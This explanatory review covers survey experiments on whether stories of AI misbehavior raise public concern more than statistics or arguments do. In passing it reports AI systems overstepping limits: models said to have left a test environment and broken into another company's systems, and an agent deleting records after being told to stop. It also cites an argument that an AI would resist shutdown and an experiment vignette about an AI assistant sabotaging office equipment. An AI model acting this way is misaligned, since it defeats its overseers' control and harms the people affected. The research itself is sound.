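# Do concrete examples of AI misbehavior change how the public sees AI risk? The experimental evidence

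## What the question asks and how a survey experiment can answer it

Researchers who study AI risk communication measure how messages about the dangers of artificial intelligence change what the public thinks, fears and wants from government. These dangers range from current harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, to the possible loss of human control over advanced systems or human extinction caused by them. Few people read technical papers on these dangers. They are more likely to see a news story, a statistic, an argument or a scientist's warning, and campaigners have to choose which of these to use.

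Many campaigners favor telling stories about AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. They argue that concrete harms close at hand raise more concern. The post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* similarly recommends vivid stories, preferably with a human face. Since July 2026, campaigners have had a striking real case to cite, the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

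The claim being tested is that a concrete example raises concern about AI, or support for regulating it, more than a statistical message, an abstract argument or an expert warning does. This comparison makes the claim harder to test than it looks.

### Four kinds of message, three outcomes

The sample wordings below are invented.

- A concrete example is a specific case, real or made up, of an AI system causing harm or acting against its instructions. "A chatbot told a retired teacher to stop taking her heart medication, and she did."
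- A statistical message describes the scale of a harm in numbers, with no individual case. "Chatbots give dangerous medical advice in 4% of conversations about health."
- An abstract argument is reasoning about why advanced AI could be dangerous, with no case that has happened. "A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off."
- An expert warning gets its force from who says it, such as a prominent scientist or the head of an AI company.

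Real messages often mix these. A scientist who recounts the teacher's story gives both an expert warning and a concrete example, so if listeners become more worried, nobody can tell which of the two caused it.

The outcomes also need to be kept separate. Concern is a feeling, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is a belief, and support for a policy is a preference about what government should do. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between what people think, feel and do, and caution that none of these translates directly into the others.

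Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* quotes a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in daily life. Many people hold grim beliefs about the distant future without worrying about them, but Wilson finds the gap puzzling and expects the 22% to worry.

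Careful writers also confuse these outcomes. In September 2026 the polling institute at Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival; 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds these up and writes that 73% believe there is such a risk. Most of them probably do, but the poll measured concern, and a "somewhat concerned" person might put the chance at 1% or at 40%. Policy support is separate again, because someone can be frightened of AI and still doubt that the government would regulate it well.

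### What random assignment buys

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or to join a control group, which reads no message or one unrelated to AI risk. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that, because assignment is random, researchers can treat a difference between the groups' answers as the effect of the different messages, plus some random noise. Comparing people who have heard of an AI incident with people who have not is a poor way to measure the incident's effect, because those who have heard of it follow the news more closely and may have worried more to begin with.

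In an invented experiment, a thousand people are split into two groups of 500. One group reads about an AI agent that deleted a company's customer records after an employee had told it to stop. The control group reads about gardening. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 1 to 7. The average is 4.80 in the group that read about the AI agent and 4.50 in the control group. In both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, is 1.5.

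- Difference in means: 4.80 − 4.50 = 0.30 scale points
- Standardized effect: 0.30 ÷ 1.5 = 0.20 standard deviations
- Standard error of the difference: √(1.5²/500 + 1.5²/500) ≈ 0.095
- 95% confidence interval: 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or about 0.11 to 0.49 scale points

Dividing by the standard deviation lets a reader compare studies that used different scales. The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from surveying only 1,000 people. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the example very likely raised concern, though not by much. With an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a randomly chosen reader of the example is more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the example had no effect.

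Suppose the same people also answered yes or no to a proposed licensing law, and 62% of the example group and 58% of the control group said yes. The effect is 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 10. The researchers could report that the example raised concern, but they could not tell whether it raised support for the law.

The 0.30 points in the invented study are 5% of the scale's full length. For comparison, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, told some respondents that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget, and support for foreign aid rose by 6% to 11% of the scale's length, depending on the sample. They chose that experiment partly because earlier researchers had found a large effect with it.

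### Asking before and after

Most researchers still measure the outcome only once, after the message, which *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) calls the default in political science. In a pre-post design, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after the message. Knowing where each person started removes much of the noise from people's differing views. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, researchers need roughly 200 to 600 respondents if they ask twice, compared with around 1,000 if they ask only afterwards.

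The first question may distort the second answer, either by setting people thinking about the topic or because they stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies and found little sign of distortion. Jordan and colleagues repeated the check with six experiments and 13,163 US adults, and found that asking twice shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average. It also cut the standard errors roughly in half, so they still recommend asking twice for most purposes. Readers can therefore treat effects from randomized pre-post experiments as slightly too small, if anything.

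All of this requires a control group. If everyone reads the message, a rise from the first answer to the second could come from the message, from spending a few minutes thinking about AI, or from a wish to please the researcher.

That wish produces what researchers call a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. This is an old concern about survey experiments, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, looked for demand effects across five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants, and argue that several features of online survey experiments protect against them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later evidence and conclude that the likely impact is limited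 and that good design normally deals with it. Design matters here because someone who reads an alarming text about AI and is then asked whether it alarmed them can easily guess what the researcher wants.

Ceiling effects, by contrast, make a message look weaker than it is. The 38% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned had already picked the strongest answer, so no message could move them up. Suppose a text raises the answers of one in ten people below the top of a four-step scale by one step. The average rises by 0.10 if nobody starts at the top, but by only 0.062 if 38% do. A scale from 0 to 100 leaves more room for answers to rise. Ceilings also shrink the measured differences between messages, because neither a strong text nor a weak one can raise answers that are already at the top.

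### Why "did this change your mind?" is weak evidence

A simpler method, which pollsters often use, is to show people a message and ask whether it changed their view. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that the answers are badly misleading, largely because people report their current opinion rather than how it changed.

One of their tests concerned Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Few respondents would have heard of him. Graham and Coppock asked some of them directly whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other respondents took part in an experiment in which a random half never saw the accusation and everyone rated their support for him on a seven-point scale.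 The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats' support (0.02 points) but lowered Republicans' support by about two points. The direct question was misleading about which party's support had fallen because Democrats, who were never going to vote for Cornish, used it to express their opposition.

Across ten pieces of information and two parties, answers to the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons. That is no better than chance, although some of the true effects were probably near zero, where the sign of the experimental estimate is partly chance too. The groups were also small. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* reports that 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question about Cornish.

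People often fail to notice when their own views change. In three experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked respondents whether their view had moved since earlier in the same survey. Among those whose answers had moved, 39% reported the change correctly, half said nothing had changed, and the rest named the wrong direction.

The problem affects questions about worry as well as those about politicians. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes an experiment on a new COVID variant. When the company asked people directly, 39% said they had become more concerned. When it asked a separate group how concerned they were and how concerned they would have been without the news, the share was 17%.

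### Wilson's pilot

In Wilson's own study, 100 people in the United States read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The survey took three minutes on average, including the reading, the questions and the payment details. Wilson concludes that public concern about AI is "highly tractable", meaning easy to shift.

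The design cannot show that the text raised concern. Everyone read a text about AI risk, so there is no control group, and Wilson did not measure anyone's concern beforehand. The 79% comes from asking people directly whether they had changed, a kind of question that Graham and Coppock found unreliable. A reader who had worried about AI for years could easily have ticked "much more concerned" even if the text had not changed their view.

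The answer options also bias the result toward greater concern. Respondents could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three grades of "more concerned", which Wilson scored from −1 to 3. Someone who answered at random would choose a "more concerned" option 60% of the time and score 1.0 on average. The actual average was 1.50. The question also mentioned loss of control and human extinction, which made its purpose plain. Of the 100 respondents, 20 were Wilson's friends and family.

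Wilson assigned people to the four texts at random, so the comparison among the texts is an experiment, though a very small one with 25 readers per text. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest for concern, at 1.88. A summary of expert opinion scored 1.52, an analogy about an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company scored 1.36, and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally scored 1.24. But differences at least this large would occur about 18% of the time even if all four texts worked equally well (p = .179), and Wilson says the comparison is inconclusive.

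He also reports an effect size for concern, a Cohen's f of 0.228, which measures how far apart the four groups' averages are relative to the spread within the groups. He interprets this as a moderate impact of the reading on concern, but it only compares the four texts with one another and doesn't measure how much reading any of them changed people. With four groups of 25, chance alone typically produces an f of around 0.17.

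Even a much larger version of the study would have had trouble testing whether concreteness matters, because the texts do not divide into concrete and abstract. Two real incidents, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor and a Meta model that made up scientific papers, appear in both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring text. Reading time also differed, with readers spending more than four minutes on the loss-of-control story and about a minute and a half on the expert summary.

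### Against no message, or against another message

Suppose the invented experiment had a third group of 500, who read a statistical message about how often AI agents delete data against instructions.

| Group | Average concern (1 to 7) | Difference from control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.50 | | |
| Statistical message | 4.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| Concrete example | 4.80 | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.49 |

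Both the concrete example and the statistic raise concern about AI. The difference between the two is 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.29, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that concreteness added anything. An experiment has to compare an example with another message to test whether the form of the news matters, because comparing it with no message only tests whether people respond to bad news about AI.

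In that comparison, both groups read something worrying about AI and can guess equally well what the researcher hopes to hear, so much of any demand effect cancels out. But the comparison needs far more respondents. A researcher would need about 3,500 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 points on this scale. A study with a few hundred people that finds no difference between an example and a statistic therefore barely tests the claim about concreteness.

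The two texts must also describe the same harm, with equal severity, and have similar length and the same kind of source, so that they differ only in form. If the example is about a death and the statistic is about spam, any difference in responses could come from the harm rather than the form. Any single story may be unusually gripping or dull, so a careful researcher writes several examples and several statistical messages and averages the results across them.

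## Experiments that compare vivid cases with statistics and definitions

Psychologists compared stories with statistics for decades before anyone did so for AI risk. Most of their experiments concern charity, health or advertising, but they give a rough idea of how large a difference to expect and how often it fails to appear.

### What research on other subjects predicts

Exemplification theory, as *Exemplification Theory in Health and Risk Messaging* explains it, holds that people store and retrieve simple, concrete and emotionally arousing depictions of events, called exemplars, more easily than abstract ones, and so rely on them later when they judge what the world is like. If the theory is right, someone who read both of the invented messages about medical chatbots would remember the teacher who stopped taking her heart medication and forget the 4%. A meta-analysis, which pools the results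 of earlier studies, supports the prediction. Across 26 comparisons with 5,480 people, messages with exemplars persuaded more than messages with base rates or with no exemplar. The details are less settled. *Exemplification effects*, by Spence, Lachlan and colleagues, reanalyzed three studies, on terrorism, food ingredients and bed bugs, and concluded that the process seems to work differently in men and women, while the medium may hardly matter.

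The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help a particular person more readily than anonymous or statistical victims. The usual example is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. Strangers sent her family large sums in the two days before her rescue, though the millions of young children who die of hunger or disease every year attract far less notice. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes. One is that a single victim is her own reference group, so saving Jessica meant saving everyone in the group, whereas the same money would save only a tiny share of the world's hungry children. If that is the main cause, the effect may not carry over to surveys about AI, because respondents are not deciding whether to save anyone.

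A story about a named person usually contains more information than a statistic, and readers may be responding to that extra information. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, controlled for this by choosing who would receive the help without telling givers anything about that person. People still cared more about a victim who had already been chosen than about one who had not.

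The effect has not held up well since. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), which became a standard demonstration, compared donations to an identifiable victim with donations after statistics about some three million starving people. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, they found no effect. The kind of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in the outcome, and the 95% interval reached only to 0.3%, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. A preregistered replication of another well-known experiment, with 2,003 Americans, found that people were no more willing to contribute to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim.

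A meta-analysis of 41 earlier comparisons had already found a small average effect on helping, a correlation of .05, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was most reliable when people saw a photograph of a child in poverty and were asked for money. Pictures seemed to matter, since names and ages without a picture produced a correlation of only .01.

That meta-analysis found that identified victims drew more help than a single unidentified victim (r = .13), but hardly more than an unidentified group (r = .01). The second result is especially discouraging for a campaigner choosing between a case and a statistic, because a statistical message describes a group. The difference between the two effects narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .053), so it could be chance. Still, much of the evidence for the identifiable victim effect seems to come from comparisons with a single unidentified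 victim, which such a campaigner would never need to make.

Donations also measure something different from policy views. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports experiments that measured donations, volunteering and support for policies. Appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many on any of these measures.

Research on vividness looks more encouraging. Psychologists usually call information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the reader in time or space. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 people. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than non-vivid ones, and intentions by 0.39 more.

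Those figures are probably too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a nonsignificant result without the numbers needed to calculate an effect. Where an experiment had several levels of vividness, they compared the highest with the lowest. The experiments were also small, averaging 176 participants. One of them, with 53 passers-by, found an effect on attitudes of 1.52 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The experiments also differed in what they counted as vivid, from photographs instead of diagrams to concrete wording. One that compared personal stories with impersonal ones found an effect on intentions of only 0.05.

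Blondé and Girandola also describe two earlier experiments in which people found vivid messages more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. Someone who calls a story powerful may therefore not have changed their opinion because of it.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when emotional engagement is high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affects the reader personally. Statistics persuade more when the threat is mild, the issue is unrelated to health, or the harm falls on other people. AI risk does not fit clearly into either group. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a health issue and could affect the reader, while an AI system that breaks into a company's servers may be a severe threat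 but mostly affects other people.

Environmental risks are perhaps a closer parallel to AI risk, because they too are often remote and hard to picture. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that narratives raised perceived risk and people's intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances, and was stronger when the numbers were local.

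Averages like these only weakly predict how well any one message will work. A review covering 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, including whether to use a narrative, found a typical average correlation of about .10, or 0.2 standard deviations. Results varied so much between studies that the option with the better average could easily do worse the next time. For AI, it would be reasonable to expect the advantage of stories over statistics to be between zero and a third of a standard deviation. The large recent replications suggest an advantage near the bottom of that range.

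### One victim or the scale of the problem

Tabi Ward led the closest direct test for her honours thesis, which is summarized in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. In June 2023, her team had ChatGPT draft short stories about risks that included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scope of the problem. The team then edited the stories to keep features such as length and tone the same.

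The study recruited 1,794 members of the public in the US, the UK and Australia through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. This design is much better than most in this literature because it compares two worrying messages with each other, covers several risks, and measures people's initial concern.

Concern rose after every kind of story. The post doesn't say by how much and mentions no control group, so readers can't tell how much of the rise the stories caused. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the versions.

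People who read about an individual victim ended up 0.06 scale points more concerned than people who read the statistics (95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.11, p = .016). The reported coefficient is −0.06 only because the team coded the victim version as 1 and the statistical version as 2. The average difference would be the same if six in every hundred readers answered one point higher and the rest gave the same answer.

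How much a 0.06-point difference matters depends on the length of the scale, which the post does not include. On a five-point scale, it would be 1.5% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest, and on a seven-point scale, 1%. If answers had a standard deviation of one point, a randomly chosen reader of a victim story would be more concerned than a randomly chosen reader of the statistics about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the two had the same effect.

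The direction of the result is fairly certain, but the effect is tiny, and it fits the disappointing findings on charity better than it fits the advice to make AI risks vivid. The result looks better for individual cases given that the statistical versions described harm to many people and the victim versions described harm to one. If readers responded mainly to the amount of harm, the statistical versions should have had a clearly larger effect, but theirs was slightly smaller. A campaigner with one good case and no figures is therefore at no obvious disadvantage.

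The number of stories limits the result more than the number of readers does. Each risk had only one pair of texts, so a single unusually gripping victim or unusually dull set of figures could produce a difference of 0.06. According to the post, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story described a hypothetical future event, while the others came from news reports. This counts slightly against the idea that concrete examples are powerful because they are true. But a nerve agent is also much deadlier than a biased camera, so we can't tell whether being hypothetical made the story more compelling, less compelling or neither.

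### Does vividness explain the difference?

Participants also rated how vivid their story was and how controllable the risk felt. Ward's team used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a message's effect that occurs through an intermediate step from the part that does not. The table gives their results with the signs reversed, so a positive number means more concern among readers of the victim version. The intervals for the total and the remainder are derived from the published coefficients and p-values.

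| Part of the effect | Scale points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Through vividness | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Through perceived control | −0.002 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Remainder | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

Vividness accounts for about two-thirds of the difference, and the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team concluded that vividness fully mediated the effect, but that conclusion is too strong because the interval for the remainder is wide enough to include the total effect.

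One of the post's figure captions describes the victim stories as less vivid than the statistical ones. This is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts the main text, and if it were right, the analysis would mean that the more vivid people found a story, the less it worried them.

The larger difficulty is with the method. To use invented numbers, suppose readers rate the victim stories 0.4 points more vivid than the statistical ones, and that among people who read the same version, each extra point of vividness goes with 0.1 points more concern. Multiplying the two gives 0.04, the effect "through vividness".

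Readers were randomly assigned to a version, so the stories did cause the 0.4 gap in vividness ratings. But nobody was randomly assigned to find a story vivid, so the 0.1 link between vividness and worry may not be causal. Some readers become absorbed in whatever they read, and they will tend both to call a story vivid and to report more worry, even if vividness itself has no effect. If these readers account for half of the 0.1, the true effect through vividness is 0.02. Causation could also run the other way, with people calling a story vivid because it frightened them.

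A story about one victim differs from a statistic in more than vividness. It may arouse more sympathy or anger, or make readers think the same thing could happen to them. If one of these reactions accompanies vividness and researchers don't measure it, they will attribute its effect to vividness. Ward's team tested only one alternative explanation, perceived control.

Two recent experiments on other subjects suggest caution here. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalized, AI-generated scenarios meant to make distant policy issues feel close. In the study on science funding, participants who received a scenario scored 0.80 standard deviations higher than a placebo group on an index of how close the issue felt, but their attitudes toward science funding were only 0.09 standard deviations higher, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.24. These outcomes differ from how vivid a story seems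 and how much people worry about AI, but the result shows that a message can greatly change the feeling that is supposed to persuade people while hardly changing their opinion.

In the comments under *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a reader asked whether the team had used causal mediation analysis and whether they could share the data. The reply was that the data and code were on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, in SPSS format, but it did not address causal mediation. That method would have helped somewhat, because researchers using it must state their assumptions and can check how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result away, though they cannot rule out such a cause.

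A better test would vary vividness directly, using four texts instead of two. There would be a graphic and a flat version of both a story about one victim and a story about many. If vividness is what matters, the graphic account of many victims should worry people about as much as the graphic account of one.

### What readers objected to

Ward's team wanted to draw practical lessons for people who write about AI. As an example, they contrasted two passages. In one, a thought experiment, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry identical to another down to its cells. The other describes AI systems that earn money, rent more hardware and soon number in the billions. The team suggested that readers would find the second easier to imagine and so more worrying. The example annoyed some of the team's own readers.

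A commenter replied that the strawberry example is meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to worry anyone, and that it comes up deep in a conversation about that problem. The reply conceded this, and could also have conceded that the experiment tested neither passage and that neither has an identifiable victim. The advice to choose vivid analogies rests on the mediation analysis, which is the weakest part of the study.

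The same commenter objected to concern as a goal, arguing that more concern is a good sign if people have understood something true but a bad thing to aim for otherwise. In its reply, the team acknowledged that it had been imprecise about the outcome. It had already said in a footnote that it was not judging whether more concern is good, and that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power. The objection is still fair, because the ratings cannot be used to tell whether a reader learned something about AI or was just upset by a sad story.

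Another reader, commenting on a cross-posted copy of the study, doubted that the finding applies to extinction or the loss of human control over AI, and thought that very specific stories about such things tend to backfire. The reader offered no data, but the worry is plausible. Each added detail in a story about the future gives skeptics something to call far-fetched, a problem that a news report about a deepfake doesn't have. Ward's team acknowledged part of the problem, noting that an existential catastrophe would have billions of victims and hasn't happened yet. Their nerve-agent story suggests that an invented future victim can hold people's attention, though killing someone with a chemical weapon is much easier to picture than losing control of AI.

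### Definitions with and without examples

An experiment by the website Clearer Thinking appears at first to contradict Ward's. In October 2025 the site asked 403 Americans how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how the site randomly assigned 200 of them to read a one-sentence definition of each problem and the other 203 to read the same definitions followed by longer descriptions with examples. Everyone rated each problem from 0, "not at all concerned", to 4, "extremely concerned".

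The definition of AI misinformation, for instance, mentions deepfakes, fabricated text and swarms of bots. The longer description adds a 2014 hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant, which many people attribute to Russia, and a Russian campaign in which AI bots posed as Americans to spread propaganda about Ukraine.

People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information "made no difference" to people's concern, and that vivid detail did not reliably raise it.

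The second statement is accurate, but the first is not, because a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The median participant's average score was 2.63, and three-quarters of participants scored above 2, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. The difference of 0.14 points is therefore about 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.35. If longer descriptions raise concern by 0.14 points, an experiment with 200 people in each group would detect it only about a third of the time.

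The two AI studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Ward's team found a significant difference of 0.06 points. Clearer Thinking found a larger difference of 0.14, which was not significant because the sample was less than a quarter of the size and the comparison did not account for each person's starting point. Neither study gives reason to expect a big effect or shows that the effect is zero.

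Travis M. offers three explanations for the weak result. Participants may have had settled views, since 74% said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. They may already have been too worried to become much more worried. Or their concern may depend on values as much as on facts.

Of these explanations, a ceiling effect is the least convincing. The median was 2.63 on a scale that goes up to 4, so ratings had considerable room to rise, although those for some individual problems and from some anxious people were probably near the top. Settled views are a more plausible explanation. If they were the reason, the longer descriptions should have moved people who knew little about AI more than people who knew a lot, but that comparison is missing. The main evidence for values is that the examples had about as small an effect as political orientation or spirituality did, which is weak evidence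 for any conclusion about what drives concern.

Another possible explanation is that people mostly see AI as a problem for others, and Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes tend to do badly on such subjects. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% of participants chose one of the two highest levels of concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% did so for its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society.

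But the longer descriptions don't really test the effect of anecdotes, because they mix cases with explanations and arguments. Some have no specific case, including those on superintelligence, inequality, concentration of power and AI suffering. The description of superintelligence is an abstract argument that an AI told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Other descriptions contain material that could reassure readers. The one on biased algorithms, for example, ends with the point that human biases may be harder to find and fix than AI biases.

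Some of the short definitions already contain examples. The one on scams mentions fake text messages and the cloned voice of someone the reader knows, so both groups had something concrete to picture. The two groups' texts therefore differed less in concreteness than the labels "definition" and "full description" suggest. Participants given the full descriptions also had to read 16 of them, and some probably began to skim.

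### Misuse, faulty products and disobedient systems

In nearly all of these cases, people misuse AI or a product works badly. In Ward's study, deepfakes and chemical weapons depend on someone who wants to do harm, and biased facial recognition is a faulty product. Harmful chatbots come closest to misbehavior, though a chatbot can give dangerous answers without going against anyone's instructions. None of the Clearer Thinking descriptions involves a real system that acted against its instructions. They include scammers who clone voices, police who use facial recognition to find a man in a stadium, and an image generator that drew some of America's founding fathers as Black.

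Participants' answers reflect the same emphasis. The three problems that worried them most were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of them things that people do with AI. Superintelligence came 13th of 16, although the gaps among the middle items were small. (Political views barely predicted overall concern.)

The victim of the Hugging Face incident was a company rather than a person, so the identifiable victim effect, if it exists at all, can do little for a campaigner who cites the break-in. The incident is striking because of how the models behaved, which neither experiment varied. Ward's team varied whether readers were shown one victim or many, and Clearer Thinking varied how much readers learned about each problem.

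The difference could matter in either direction. Someone who reads about a cloned voice can decide that scammers are dangerous without changing their opinion of AI. That is harder when no human culprit is involved, and readers may also start to wonder about other AI systems, an effect researchers call spillover. On the other hand, a break-in at a software company is remote from most people's lives, so they may find it easier to dismiss than a phone call in their daughter's voice.

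## Experiments in which one AI system's misconduct changes judgments of others

A story about one AI system's misconduct can change someone's view of AI risk only if they take it as evidence about other systems too. Concrete examples depend on this spillover more than statistics or abstract arguments do. A statistic about how often chatbots give dangerous advice already covers many chatbots, and an abstract argument can cover any AI that has a goal.

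### An assistant that sabotages its own office

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments using a short invented story about an office assistant facing an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloads malware onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts everyone else's work, and many colleagues are scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant downloads ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing goes wrong. About half the participants read that the assistant was an AI, and the rest read that it was human.

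Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave badly in six ways, on a scale from 1 to 7. One item was whether it would do something illegal even if an authority figure had told it not to. They answered the same questions about a wider group. In the first experiment, with 720 Americans, the group was chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, with 684, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the wider groups were AIs and humans in general. Higher ratings in the table mean participants expected more bad behavior.

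| Culprit | Rise in the culprit's rating | Group | Group after neutral story | Group after misconduct | Rise in the group's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistant | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistant | 2.63 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

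One AI's sabotage clearly made people think worse of AIs in general. The rise was 1.10 points (95% interval about 0.8 to 1.4), or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, far more than any plausible advantage of stories over statistics. But a large difference is much easier to find here, because the story of misconduct was compared with a story in which nothing goes wrong rather than with another worrying message. The neutral story may even have reassured people by showing an AI that did its job, which would widen the gap.

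A gloomy story might also lower people's opinion of everyone. Manoli and colleagues could check this in the second experiment because every participant rated both AIs and humans. The spillover to AIs remained when they took the ratings of humans into account.

The "double standard" in the title refers to how much ratings changed. In absolute terms, participants judged humans more harshly. Those who had read about an AI saboteur gave AIs in general a 3.61, while those who had read about a human gave humans in general about 4.1, regardless of what the human had done. Manoli and colleagues also write that, in the first experiment, misconduct hurt the chatbot's rating more than the human assistant's, but their averages show a larger drop for the human assistant (2.63 points) than for the chatbot (1.90).

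Manoli and colleagues suggest two reasons why spillover did not extend to humans in general: people see humans as varied but AIs as much the same, and they lack the experience with AIs to have stable views of them. If inexperience is the main reason, spillover should shrink as people use more AI systems and hear about more incidents. The experiments can't show whether these explanations are right, partly because the second differed from the first in three ways: the assistant had a name, the groups were broader, and everyone rated both groups. In the first experiment, spillover to chatbots was larger than spillover to human assistants, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

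These results also come from people who accepted the premise. Manoli and colleagues excluded 321 of their 1,732 recruits, many for failing to identify the assistant correctly as an AI or a human. Some of those excluded may have found it hard to imagine a chatbot making excuses for late work.

### Algorithms that get benefits wrong

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Their 13 preregistered experiments, mostly about government benefits, had 3,724 participants. Several used real news articles and varied one detail. In one, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the original report, and half read that a person had. They then rated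 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get similar calculations wrong in Kentucky.

The table shows six of the experiments. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and the last column gives the gap in standard deviations.

| Subject of the failure | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
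| Social security | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Aid to poor families | 201 parents or expectant parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The gap appeared among technology workers too, and in the unemployment experiment it did not depend on people's scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. It also appeared in what people said they would do. Parents who had read about a failed algorithm were asked about applying for family aid in a state that used an algorithm, and parents in the other group were asked about a state that used a person. The first group was less willing to apply, by 0.55 standard deviations.

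However, these experiments had no group that read about a success and no group that read nothing, so the gaps do not measure how much the failure changed people's views. People may expect algorithms to mishandle benefits more often than officials do, whether or not they have heard about the Arkansas case.

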